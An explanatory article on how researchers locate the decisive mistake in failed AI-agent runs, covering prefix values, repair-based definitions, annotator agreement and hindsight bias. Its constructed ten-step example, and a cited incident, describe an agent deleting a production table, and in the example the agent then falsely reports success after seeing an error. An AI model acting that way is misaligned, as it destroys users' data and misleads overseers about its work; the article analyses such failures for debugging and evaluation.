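# Judging long agent trajectories when one step contains the decisive mistake

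## What is the decisive step of a failed run?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task through tools such as a command line, a web browser or a database. It writes out some reasoning, issues a command, reads the result and repeats this until it declares the task finished or reaches its step limit. The ordered record of one attempt is called a trajectory, or run. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides 2,518 runs from software engineering, computer use and science into steps, each consisting of a thought, an action and the observation that the environment returned. Its runs on terminal tasks average 33 steps. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,140 failed runs, instead uses whatever events the original systems logged as steps. Its runs average 156 steps, but the two averages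 count different units.

A rater judges a run or its steps. The rater may be a person or another language model, which researchers call a judge. Developers use ratings for both debugging and training. Outcome supervision trains a model on a verdict about the final result alone, while process supervision trains it on verdicts about individual steps. The distinction goes back at least to *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared the two on mathematics. A learner under outcome supervision can read every step of the run but, as *The Critical Horizon* (2026) explains, has no labels for whether each step was correct. In both settings, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the verdicts. An outcome reward model scores whole runs and a process reward model scores steps, in the usage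 of *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) and most other work.

A pass/fail verdict on a run doesn't show which of its tens or hundreds of steps a failure came from, and anyone who wants to repair or train the agent needs to know that. This step is usually called the decisive step, but researchers define it differently. Some mean the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. Others mean the step at which the agent's chance of success fell the most, or the step that a careful reader, looking back, judges to have settled the outcome. On many runs, these definitions pick out the same step. When they don't, a rater's answer can be right under one definition and wrong under another.

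### A constructed run

Suppose an agent must delete one leftover table from a test database and change nothing else. The run takes ten steps.

| Step | What the agent does, and what comes back | Prefix value after the step | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | 0.80 | |
| 1 | Lists the project's files | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | Opens the configuration file, which gives two addresses with the labels "production" and "test" | 0.80 | 0 |
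| 3 | Connects to the production address and notes in its reasoning that this is the test database | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Lists the tables | 0.30 | 0 |
| 5 | Looks at the columns of one table | 0.30 | 0 |
| 6 | Counts the table's rows | 0.30 | 0 |
| 7 | Deletes the table; the command goes through | 0 | 0.30 |
| 8 | Lists the tables again; the deleted one is gone | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | Runs the project's checks; an error reports a missing table | 0 | 0 |
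| 10 | Reports that the clean-up succeeded | 0 | 0 |

The prefix value is the probability that the same agent succeeds if it continues from that point. If we restored everything to its state after step 4 and let the agent continue a hundred times, in about thirty of those runs it would check the address again before deleting anything, go back, and finish the job properly. After step 7, no continuation succeeds, because the agent has no access to a backup. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, estimate this probability on real coding runs by rebuilding intermediate states, restarting the agent from each of them many times, and counting successes.

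The figures in the table are invented, but the accident is plausible. In July 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) reported that the model Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database, which backups restored only in part. That agent admitted the loss, but the agent in the constructed example reports success, so the rater has more to find out.

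### Mistakes, drops and symptoms

The first mistake is the earliest step that was wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point. Rahman and colleagues set three conditions for calling a step an error. The agent must commit to something, in thought or in action, and not merely read. The commitment must be wrong given what the agent knew then. It must also lead the task away from any path that could still solve it. Step 3 meets these conditions, because the agent had read both labels one step earlier. Steps 4 to 6 take place in the wrong database but are not errors, because the agent only reads. If the configuration file itself had carried the wrong label, step 3 would have been a reasonable inference, and a rater following the rule could not call it an error.

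The condition about leaving the path needs a loose reading. Rahman and colleagues also describe runs that recover, solving the task despite a first mistake, which would be impossible if a mistake always put the solution out of reach. In the example, the agent still has a 30% chance of solving the task after step 3. So finding a first mistake, in their sense, does not by itself explain why a run failed.

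The decisive step is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Here, that is again step 3. Step 7 could also have been corrected, but it comes later.

The steepest drop is the step at which the prefix value falls most: step 3 once more, with a fall of 0.50 against 0.30 at step 7. (Shen and colleagues call this the decisive step. The name is unfortunate, since the step with the largest fall and the earliest step worth repairing need not coincide.)

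The point of no return is the step after which the agent's chance of success stays near zero, here step 7. Restarts can't prove that the chance is exactly zero, so Shen and colleagues define the point as the earliest step from which the upper confidence bound on the prefix value stays at or below 0.15. If none of 24 restarts succeeds, their bound is about 0.10, and the point qualifies.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) marks something similar by reading the runs. It annotates failed runs of coding agents with three markers: the error that determined the eventual failure, the "lock-in" after which the annotators saw no correct recovery, and the first observable sign of trouble. In one run, the agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to change into the repository's folder silently failed. The agent took the empty response for success,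 had committed itself to the wrong folder by step 6, and wrote every page there. It learned of the problem only at step 23, when the version-control program reported that it was not in a repository. The annotators put the lock-in at step 6, but the agent could presumably still have repaired the mistake at step 20 by moving the files, whereas a deleted table is beyond repair. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they call such errors unrecoverable only in the sense that they did not observe a recovery. On the constructed run, the same criterion could well put the lock-in before step 7, because this agent never rechecked its earlier work after step 3, even though restarts from step 6 would show it doing so three times in ten.

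The first symptom is the first step at which the failure becomes visible, though some runs have no symptom. Shen and colleagues, who work with coding agents, look for the first explicit signal after the agent has begun to edit files: a crash report, a failing test, or a command that exits with an error. In the database run, that signal appears at step 9, six steps after the mistake and two steps after the damage, so a rater who looks for error messages will pick a step that is too late.

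At step 10 the agent reports success despite having seen an error. This is a mistake given the evidence it had, and arguably the worst thing in the run for anyone who relies on the report. But it is neither the first mistake nor the decisive step, and it does not lower the prefix value, which was already zero. These terms all concern task success, so a rater who cares about honesty or damage needs additional criteria.

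### Defining the step by repair

Much of the later work takes its formal definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, who built a dataset of 184 failures named Who&When. The failures come from multi-agent systems, teams of language-model agents that take turns. Write $Z(\tau)=1$ if a run $\tau$ fails and $Z(\tau)=0$ if it succeeds. Now take a mistaken action at step $t$ of a failed run and replace it with a correct one. Everything before $t$ stays as it was, and the actions after $t$ change as needed "to ensure correctness". Call the resulting run $\tau^{(t)}$. The mistake at $t$ is a decisive error if the modified run succeeds, and where several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts:

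$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau)=1 \ \text{and}\ Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\,\}.$$

The original formula also carries an index for the agent that acted, since in a team the question is who as well as when.

The database run would have succeeded if the agent had connected to the test database at step 3 and acted correctly from then on. It would also have succeeded if the agent had checked the address at step 7 instead of deleting the table, and again acted correctly afterwards. If the agent had only reported the error honestly at step 10, the table would still be gone. The candidates are therefore steps 3 and 7, and the decisive step is the earlier one, step 3.

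Because the definition stipulates that every later action is right, the modified run succeeds whenever success was still possible at step $t$, however unlikely this particular agent was to achieve it. Every mistake made before the task became unsolvable therefore passes the test, and taking the minimum selects the earliest of them.

Taken literally, the definition includes mistakes the agent has already corrected. Suppose the agent mistyped a folder name at step 1 and fixed it in the next command. Correcting the typo and everything after it would make the run succeed, so the definition selects step 1, even though the typo didn't cause the failure. Zhang and colleagues note that a run may contain mistakes that do not lead to its failure, and an annotator who keeps this in mind will skip the typo. In practice, the definition means something close to "the earliest unrepaired mistake that mattered".

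The annotation rules of LongRCA Bench define the root cause as the earliest step that introduces a decisive error relevant to the failure, provided the error remains unrepaired at the end of the run. One of its cases shows why raters need to check whether each error was repaired. A team of agents planning a trip recorded the nightly prices of lodgings as totals for two nights. The agents later fixed a mistake in the food and activity budget, but the lodging total stayed wrong through every subsequent check. A rater who saw the correction and concluded that the whole budget was now correct would have missed the lodging error.

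In the example, correcting either step 3 or step 7 would have saved the run, so choosing the earliest is only a convention. Someone could reasonably ask why the step that deleted the table isn't blamed instead. When several repairs each seem able to save the run, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) falls back on rules of responsibility that separate the step that introduced an error from steps that merely carried it out, passed it on or exposed it. LongRCA Bench has such a rule for teams of agents. If a planning agent writes "connect to this address, it is the test database" and a second agent obeys, the planner's instruction is the root cause. The second agent's step qualifies only if it introduces a new error by departing from the instruction. These rules are sensible, but they are judgments about blame that no experiment on the run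 could confirm or refute.

The instructions for the three Who&When annotators also included severity, which is not in the formula. If several agents had made mistakes, the annotators were to choose the agent whose mistake was most serious, then find the decisive step among that agent's actions. If the database run were split between two agents, one that picks the database and one that deletes the table, the formula would select the first agent, but an annotator who thinks destroying live data is worse than misreading a label would select the second.

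### Letting the same agent continue

Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, keep the earliest-flip rule, but after correcting one action they let the environment and the agents run on under the same policies as before. *ReCast* (2026) likewise re-executes the run from the corrected step, without requiring the remaining steps to be free of errors. Xia and colleagues therefore test whether one correction is enough for the same agents to succeed, whereas Zhang and colleagues consider whether the task could still have been solved without further mistakes.

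Those habits are partly random, because language-model agents usually sample their next action and so may act differently in the same situation. Suppose an agent that has connected to the right database finishes the job nine times out of ten. Then one replay in ten will fail even after a perfect repair of step 3, and someone who ran only that replay would conclude that step 3 was not decisive. A worse problem is that the formula of Xia and colleagues covers all steps, not only mistakes. If we replay the run from step 1, where the agent did nothing wrong, it succeeds with probability 0.80, because the agent usually does not confuse the databases. The earliest step that "flips" the outcome is then step 1. This problem would not arise if the agent always did the same thing in the same situation, and Xia and colleagues do write the policy as a plain function. But when an agent samples its actions,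 a definition by replay has to use probabilities.

Prefix values do that. Write $h_t$ for the history of the run up to and including step $t$. Shen and colleagues define

$$V(h_t) = \Pr[\text{success} \mid h_t,\ \text{same agent},\ \text{remaining step budget}],$$

and the drop at step $t$ as $\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$. The starting value $V(h_0)$ is the agent's ordinary pass rate on the task, and the final value of a failed run is zero. Adding up the drops, each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels:

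$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t = V(h_0)-V(h_1)+V(h_1)-V(h_2)+\dots-V(h_T) = V(h_0)-V(h_T) = V(h_0).$$

Dividing each drop by $V(h_0)$ therefore gives shares of the loss that add up to one. In the database run, the starting value is 0.80, so step 3's drop of 0.50 is 62.5% of the loss and step 7's drop of 0.30 is 37.5%. Step 7 now receives a share of the loss, and the calculation doesn't require a rule about blame.

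A step that raises the agent's chances has a negative share. Suppose the agent had noted in its reasoning at step 5 that the columns looked unfamiliar, which raised its chances from 0.30 to 0.60, but had then deleted the table anyway. The drops would be 0.50 at step 3, −0.30 at step 5 and 0.60 at step 7. They still add up to 0.80, so the shares are 62.5%, −37.5% and 75%. The steepest drop is now at step 7, although the mistake at step 3 is unchanged.

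This is because prefix values depend on the agent as well as the text of the run. For the same ten steps, a more careful agent, which nearly always checks the address before it deletes anything, might have values of 0.95 at the start, 0.80 after step 3 and zero after step 7. Step 3 would then carry 16% of the loss and step 7 would carry 84%. Connecting to the wrong database matters less for this agent because it would normally catch the mistake, and the unusual event is its failure to do so this time. Neither division of the loss is the true one. Someone repairing the careful agent should look at step 7, and someone repairing the careless one should look at step 3.

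A drop in value compares what the agent did with what it does on average from that point, so a mistake the agent makes every time produces no drop. If the right database connection again leads to success nine times in ten and the wrong one three times in ten, a value of 0.80 before step 3 means that the agent picks the right database in five runs out of six. If it picked the right one in only one run out of six, the value before step 3 would be 0.40 and the drop 0.10. If it never did, the value would be 0.30 from the start and the curve would be flat at step 3, even though any reader of the transcript could see the mistake there. Habitual errors therefore show up as a low pass rate rather than a drop. The first mistake is the better concept for finding them, and a rater who names step 3 on such a run is not wrong just because the value does not change there.

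The shares also divide up the loss of success and nothing else. Step 7 has 37.5% of that loss and did all of the damage to the data. Nor is a drop always the agent's doing: if a server happens to go down during a step, the value falls although the action was sound. In a deterministic environment, where the response follows from the action, this cannot happen, and the drop equals the action's advantage with the sign reversed. (In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action is how much better it turns out than the agent's average behaviour in the same situation.)

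All of this assumes that someone can put the agent back at step $t$, which most researchers do not try to do. Xia and colleagues define the decisive step by re-running the system, but their judge only reads the log and reasons about what would happen in a re-run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object to this practice in general because a judge cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it by reading a finished transcript. They want researchers to run the experiment and provide evidence that the restored state behaves like the original.

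Restarting a run from a saved state takes more than copying files. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of 24 states in a test environment whose tools fail at random, and restored each snapshot five times. The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position of the random-number generator, and restoring it removed every difference. Comparing the copies only with one another would have missed this fault. It is unknown how much such errors change a real agent's behaviour, since the test followed a fixed script without a model, and the final scores were the same in every case. The errors may matter less for prefix values than for exact replay, because an average over many restarts needs them to draw from the same distribution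 but does not need each one to repeat the original run's random outcomes.

### Sharp drops and slow erosion

The database run has a decisive step partly because the example was written to have one. Another ten-step run might also start at 0.80 but fall to zero by losing 0.10 at each of eight steps. In those steps the agent makes small mistakes, such as skimming a long file and missing a paragraph, settling on a vague plan, skipping a check that would have taken a minute, or reading an ambiguous message in the convenient way. Each of the eight steps has a 12.5% share of the loss. If one rater names the second of them and another names the sixth, the curve gives no reason to prefer either answer.

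To tell such runs apart, Shen and colleagues compute the concentration of the loss, which is the largest drop divided by the sum of all drops, leaving out any rises:

$$C = \frac{\max_t \Delta_t^{+}}{\sum_t \Delta_t^{+}}, \qquad \Delta_t^{+}=\max(\Delta_t,0).$$

Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if $C$ is at least 0.5 and erosion if it is lower. The database run has $C = 0.50/0.80 = 0.625$, so it is a cliff. The run with eight equal drops has $C = 0.125$, so it is erosion. The threshold is a convention, and a run with two drops of 0.40 each would have $C$ of exactly 0.5 and count as a cliff, even though neither drop is larger than the other. Estimates from a limited number of restarts are also noisy. The noise creates small false drops that increase the denominator of $C$, which makes failures look more like erosion. Shen and colleagues therefore fit a curve that can only stay level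 or fall before they compute $C$, although this also flattens real recoveries. They exclude tasks on which the agent's pass rate is one in eight or less, because a run on such a task starts with so little chance of success that there is hardly any loss to locate.

Eroding runs made up 30 of the 47 failed runs whose curves Shen and colleagues measured on their main agent, but none of the formulas flags them. The formula for the steepest drop returns a step even when a run has eight nearly equal drops and one is largest by accident. The repair definition returns the earliest mistake that passes its test, whether that mistake reduced the agent's chances by half or by a twentieth. An annotation form with one box for the decisive step has the same problem, because people fill in the box even when the run eroded gradually.

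Some annotators allow for this. Rahman and colleagues have a category for diffuse failures, runs that fail without any single decisive mistake, and exclude them from their analysis of first mistakes. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) labels every step that contributed to a failure instead of choosing one. If an agent repeats the same fruitless search query several times, each repetition after the first counts as contributing, which seems fair when repetition is what made the run fail. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also argues for labeling a set of steps, but because a task often has several good solutions, so raters who favor different strategies may name different steps and all be justified. Labeling a set removes the need to pick one step, but it does not record how much each step contributed to the failure. For the database run,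 the set would be steps 3 and 7, without the 62.5% and the 37.5%.

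## How often do people agree on which step went wrong?

One careful reader of the database run could name step 3, where the agent connected to the wrong database, while another could name step 7, where it deleted the table. It is hard to know how often this happens on real runs because few teams have several people label the same run independently.

Who&When has no agreement figure for its full set of runs. The 184 runs, in which teams of agents answer general research questions, average 22 steps. Zhang and colleagues divided the runs among three experts, so only one expert labeled each run at first. The experts marked between 15% and 30% of their own labels as uncertain, debated those until all three agreed, and then checked one another's work. These percentages measure how often an expert was unsure, not how often two experts would have named the same step. An expert can be confident about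 a step that the others wouldn't choose. The team recorded how often the experts disagreed when voting on one another's labels, but only for the uncertain ones.

Zhang and colleagues, a different team, did collect independent labels for LongRCA Bench. Twenty-two graduate students in computer science read failed runs from software repair, terminal work, travel planning, service tasks and web browsing. Two or three students read each of 294 of the runs, which gives 310 pairs of labels. The students named the same step in 40.3% of pairs, and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. Counting steps up to five apart as a match raises agreement only to 50.3%, so few of the disagreements are only about exactly where an error begins. Much of the disagreement is about which agent role was at fault, which the students also named. Of the 185 pairs that differed on the step, 101 also differed on the role. When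 students blamed the same role, they chose the same step 59.0% of the time.

### Correcting for chance

Most other teams report agreement as kappa, because raw agreement can mislead when one label is much more common than the rest. Suppose two raters each mark 10 of a run's 100 steps as wrong, and 5 of those steps are the same. They agree on 5 wrong steps and 85 right ones, so their raw agreement is 90%. But two people who each marked 10 steps at random would already agree on about $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 82\%$. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

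$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa measures chance-corrected agreement among three or more raters.

In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two annotators labeled 42 runs using a list of 17 error types. They agreed on 86.8% of their decisions, but kappa was only 0.472.

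Raters agree by chance much less often when each picks one step from a long run. Two people picking at random from 50 steps would choose the same one 2% of the time, so an observed agreement of 75% gives a kappa of $(0.75 - 0.02)/0.98 = 0.74$. Kappa is roughly the share of exact matches here, so LongRCA's 40.3% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.4.

### The other datasets

By that standard, most teams report far more agreement than LongRCA does. Rahman and colleagues had two annotators independently mark the first mistake in each of their 2,518 runs, or record that there was none. Kappa was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step it was. In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) report 0.78 for RootSE, a set of 102 failed coding runs. Two people with software development experience marked the earliest decisive error in those runs. Zhao and colleagues report 0.78 to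 0.94 for their 1,184 failed terminal runs, but that range covers several kinds of label.

*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents TrajErrBench, a dataset in which three annotators named the earliest mistake responsible for each failure. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.91 on 400 airline and retail customer-service runs and 0.67 on 86 coding runs.

Two further datasets have labels for every step. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 runs of agents that answer questions, call tools or talk to customers. Two experts labelled each of the 8,509 agent steps +1 if it was correct and useful, 0 if it was neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. They agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767. Raw agreement was nearly the same in *AlphaDiana*, but kappa is much higher in *AgentProcessBench* because its labels are more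 evenly spread. The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 53% in *AgentProcessBench* and 75% in *AlphaDiana*. In MP-Bench, the dataset of *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, three experts each marked every step they considered incorrect in 289 runs. All three marked only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked.

| Dataset | Runs | Average steps | What annotators marked | Agreement |
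|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, Zhang and colleagues | 184 | 22 | decisive step | not measured on the full set |
| LongRCA Bench, Zhang and colleagues | 1,140 | 156 | earliest unrepaired decisive error | 40.3% exact |
| Traverse, Rahman and colleagues | 2,518 | 31 | first mistake, or none | κ = 0.73 |
| RootSE, Wang and colleagues | 102 | 52 | earliest decisive error | κ = 0.78 |
| Terminal runs, Zhao and colleagues | 1,184 | 42 | decisive error, lock-in, first sign, cause | κ = 0.78 to 0.94 |
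| TrajErrBench, customer service, Qi and colleagues | 400 | 29 | earliest responsible mistake | κ = 0.91 |
| TrajErrBench, coding, Qi and colleagues | 86 | 120 | earliest responsible mistake | κ = 0.67 |
| AgentProcessBench, Fan and colleagues | 1,000 | 9 | every step: +1, 0 or −1 | 89.1%, κ = 0.767 |
| MP-Bench, *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* | 289 | 23 | every incorrect step | 16.2% of marked steps unanimous |

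(The Traverse row describes the full corpus that the annotators read. The released benchmark is a selection of 1,423 runs.)

### Why the figures differ

None of these teams reports changing one part of its procedure while holding the rest fixed, so most explanations of the spread in agreement are inferences. The exception is the effect of removing ambiguous runs, which can be calculated for one dataset from published counts.

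Qi and colleagues first labeled 110 coding runs. On 24 of them no two of the three annotators named the same step, and the team left these out before computing agreement. On the other 86, pairs of annotators agreed 66.7% of the time. Agreement on the 24 was zero by definition, so the figure for all 110 runs is $0.667 \times 86/110$, or 52%. That is much closer to LongRCA's 40.3% than the published kappa suggests. (The appendix gives this kappa as 0.674. Kappa can't exceed raw agreement, so one of the two numbers must be slightly off, but not by enough to matter here.)

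Wang and colleagues filtered their runs before anyone labeled them. From 500 candidates, they removed those with ambiguous task descriptions or with tests that checked unstated requirements, which left 364. They then kept only the 102 runs with exactly one failing test, because multiple failing tests may come from separate errors. This is a reasonable way to build a benchmark with clear answers. But the kappa of 0.78 applies to runs selected for probably having one answer, so it provides little evidence about how often people would agree on the 262 runs dropped in the last step.

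Practice also seems to help. In LongRCA, pairs of students named the same step only 24.7% of the time on 100 calibration runs. In the main round, the same students, using the same definition, agreed 40.3% of the time. The two rounds used different runs, so the comparison can't show that practice caused the increase, but it suggests that part of the disagreement came from not knowing how to search a long log.

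Annotators also agree more on broad questions than on narrow ones. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports kappas of 0.77 to 0.88 on whether a computer-use agent completed its task. Hu, Shukla and Huang, in *Verifying the Verifiers*, report 0.929 on why a coding run failed, where the main distinction is between a failure of the agent and a defect in the task. When Qi and colleagues had three annotators check every step of 50 failed runs for errors, kappa was only 0.538, although the annotators had to cite explicit evidence for each error. Kappa was lower still, at 0.378, on what happened to an error afterwards (repaired, still affecting the run, or left alone without consequences). This is a problem for definitions like LongRCA's, which require the annotator to decide whether an error was still unrepaired at the end. These 50 runs came from different datasets than the runs with kappas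 of 0.91 and 0.67, so the differences in agreement may not be due only to the labeling task.

Long runs give people more to read and more candidate errors to choose from. TrajErrBench used the same annotation procedure for customer service and coding runs, and agreement fell from 0.91 for customer service at 29 steps to 0.67 for coding at 120. But the two kinds of run differ in more than length. In one airline run, the agent offered at step 25 to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline's written policy requires the same cabin class for all flights in a reservation. An annotator can point to the rule the agent broke, whereas a poor choice of where to patch a large program seldom breaks a written rule. Length also predicts little across datasets. Runs average 31 steps in Traverse, 42 in Zhao and colleagues' terminal runs and 52 in RootSE, but the kappas don't fall in that order.

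Rules about inherited errors can raise agreement without making anyone better at finding mistakes. Fan and colleagues require annotators to give −1 to every step that depends on an earlier error, until the agent corrects the error or moves to an independent subtask. In the database run, two raters who both place the error at step 3 must also give −1 to every later step, so they agree on all ten steps. If the second rater instead places the error at step 7, the two still agree on steps 1, 2 and 7 to 10, which is 60%, with a kappa of 0.29. If each had named only the step where the error began, they would not have agreed at all. So the 89.1% agreement partly reflects single judgments counted several times. Fan and colleagues introduced the rule to reduce ambiguity, and it probably does, but they don't report agreement without it.

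Finally, some runs may have gone wrong gradually, leaving annotators no single decisive step to choose. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of their failed runs, but LongRCA's form requires annotators to name one. Nobody has measured prefix values on the LongRCA runs, so we don't know how many of the distant pairs (38.1%) arose this way.

### What labels cost, and what annotators see first

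The Who&When experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on labeling, about 84 hours in total and 27 minutes per run. A LongRCA label typically took 30 to 40 minutes, so the 1,343 labels of the main round took between 670 and 900 hours. The MP-Bench experts needed about 31 minutes for runs that averaged 33 steps and 14 minutes for runs that averaged 8, or 346 hours in all. Verdicts on whole runs also take a long time. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, spent roughly 800 hours on pass-or-fail labels for 1,019 computer-use runs, with three annotators per run and senior reviewers for the runs on which they disagreed.

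Because annotation is expensive, teams cut back on second annotators. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), a dataset of failed search runs, a language model proposes regions that may contain an error, and a single annotator verifies, corrects or discards them. The annotator also marks a span of acceptable steps around the chosen one to allow for some ambiguity, but without a second annotator's choice to compare, we can't tell whether the span is wide enough. *ReCast* uses even less human review. Three models vote on the step, and people review only the 384 of 1,496 runs without a majority. A label the models agree on may therefore be an error they share.

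Other teams show model drafts to every annotator. Zhao and colleagues' annotators start from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6. Qi and colleagues' annotators see proposals from three models and details of the failed tests or unmet requirements. Fan and colleagues added official solutions and three sets of model labels after pilot studies showed that annotators were less consistent on complex tasks, but don't say how much these additions helped.

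Showing annotators the same draft can raise their agreement even if the draft is no more accurate than they are. Suppose two annotators working alone would name the same step in 40% of runs, and each would match the draft equally often. If each then adopts the draft's step in half of the runs, independently of the other, both adopt it in a quarter of runs and always agree there. In the other three quarters, they still agree 40% of the time. Overall agreement rises to $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.40 = 55\%$.

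Two papers compared the final labels with the models' drafts to check whether the drafts had biased the final labels. In AgentProcessBench, the final labels match the three models on 66.9% to 72.1% of steps, and Fan and colleagues conclude that the models did not fundamentally bias the experts. In Qi and colleagues' TrajErrBench, the match for individual models ranges from 53.2% to 76.8% on customer-service runs and from 31.4% to 55.8% on coding runs.

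These comparisons show that annotators didn't simply copy one model, but little else. The three match rates on TrajErrBench's coding runs add up to 136%, so every final label could still have come from one of the three drafts. A match may also mean that the model and the annotator independently found the right step. To separate these cases, a team would have to give drafts to only a random half of its annotators, and none of these teams reports doing so.

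### Knowing that the run failed

Annotators usually know how the run ended. LongRCA's students saw the evaluator's result, and Qi and colleagues' annotators saw the final failure. Such knowledge changes judgments, as Fischhoff showed in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He had people read about an obscure historical conflict and told different groups that different endings were true. People rated the ending they were given as more probable than readers without that information did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

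Fischhoff's result is about probabilities. Outcome bias affects how people judge the quality of a decision, which is closer to what annotators do. Baron and Hershey, in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), described medical decisions and monetary gambles to students, along with everything the decision-maker had known. The students rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the decision had turned out well. The students who were asked whether outcomes should count said no, but outcomes still influenced their ratings.

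How much this matters depends on the label. The decisive step is defined in retrospect, so an annotator needs to know that the run failed before looking for it. The first mistake depends instead on the evidence the agent had at the time. Suppose the configuration file in the database run had called the two addresses "main" and "secondary" instead of "production" and "test". An annotator who reads only as far as step 3 might find the agent's guess defensible, while one who knows that a production table is gone is more likely to call it careless.

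Rahman and colleagues tell annotators to judge each step without hindsight, which is the right instruction for labeling a first mistake. But Fischhoff's participants had a similar instruction, and it did not remove hindsight bias. High agreement doesn't rule out the bias either, because two annotators who share the same hindsight will tend to agree on the same unfair label. The older experiments make it likely that there is some bias on agent runs, but its size is unknown because none of the teams in the table describes comparing annotators who knew the outcome with annotators who didn't.

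### Can several answers be right?

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* attributes such disagreement to readers' different ideas of the right strategy. If a team of agents starts by writing code, a reader who expected a web search may blame that choice, while a reader who finds the code acceptable will blame a later step. On this view both readers are right, and a benchmark that accepts only one step will reject good answers.

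MP-Bench used three experts, hired through a freelance platform and screened with interviews and test cases. They worked without suggested answers, marking each step they judged incorrect, giving a reason, and describing what the agent should have done. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 56.1% were marked by only one, 27.8% by two, and 16.2% by all three. These shares imply that when one expert marked a step, any other given expert had also marked it about 48% of the time. Disagreement between experts reached as high as about 60%.

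The experts disagreed a lot, but they were answering a different question from the one in Who&When or LongRCA Bench. They had to mark every incorrect action, including each repetition of the same failure. Suppose all three experts mark step 3 of the database run, two also mark step 7, one marks step 9 and one marks step 10. Half of the marked steps are then marked by only one expert and only a quarter by all three, even though everyone agrees on step 3. The published percentages don't show how often the experts would have agreed on the most important step.

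A mark made by only one expert doesn't necessarily reflect a different strategy. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), which deals with errors in medical text, says agreement may be low because annotators overlook things, label something incorrectly, or have a real difference of opinion. Its remedy is adjudication, in which someone reviews the conflicting labels to determine which of these happened. MP-Bench instead keeps every mark and ranks steps by how many experts marked them, so a step that two experts overlooked gets the same rank as one on which they had good reason to differ.

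Some labels also seem to conflict because they mark different things. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares new labels for the step where an error originated with the older labels for the decisive step in 88 Who&When runs. It counts the two as conflicting only when the origin comes after the decisive step.

The other datasets give the argument mixed support. On TrajErrBench's customer-service runs, annotators agreed on one step 91.2% of the time. The drafts and failure details may have helped, but it is unlikely that several answers were equally good on most of those runs. On 24 of the 110 coding runs, three trained annotators chose three different steps despite the same help, which gives MP-Bench more support. In LongRCA Bench, two experts reviewed the conflicting labels, and the team dropped only 60 of 1,200 runs for unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or weak evidence.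 This result and the improvement after calibration suggest that many of the students' disagreements were oversights. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the experts had to settle on one step and had rules for breaking ties.

 On balance, several defensible answers are probably common on open-ended tasks and rare where written rules settle what counts as an error.

The MP-Bench paper also makes the stronger claim that language models have looked bad at finding the faulty step mainly because benchmarks accept only one answer. In its tests, each model reads a run three times, and the steps it names most often are ranked first. The score, from 0 to 1, is higher when the steps with the most expert marks are near the top of the ranking. On the longer runs, the best model scores 0.44 and a random ranking scores 0.13. On the shorter runs, they score 0.79 and 0.31.

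The models clearly do better than chance, but this doesn't show that single-answer scoring was the problem. The near-random results on Who&When came from older models and a different measure. Newer models also do better under the old scoring. In the LongRCA team's tests, five methods running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash named the exact Who&When step in 30% to 36% of runs, compared with 14.2% for the best method in the original paper. The MP-Bench results don't include a direct test, which would score the same answers on the same runs in both ways. A model's repeated answers also differ from one another much as the experts' do, which the MP-Bench paper interprets as a sign of multiple valid perspectives, but a model that was partly guessing would show the same pattern.

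LongRCA's duplicate labels allow a rough check of how much scores depend on which annotator's label is used. For the 294 runs with more than one human label, LongRCA Bench rescored the same model answers 10,000 times, replacing the official step with that of a randomly drawn annotator. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reading the whole log in one prompt, matched 7.8% of the official steps and an average of 8.3% of the drawn ones. Counting a match with any annotator as correct could at most double the 8.3% on runs with two labels and triple it on the eight runs with three, which would keep the score below 18%. The model therefore mostly named steps that no annotator had chosen on these runs. For the best method, which averaged 23.5% against the drawn labels, the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 48%, so the choice of scoring could matter a good deal.

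## How accurately do language models find the step?

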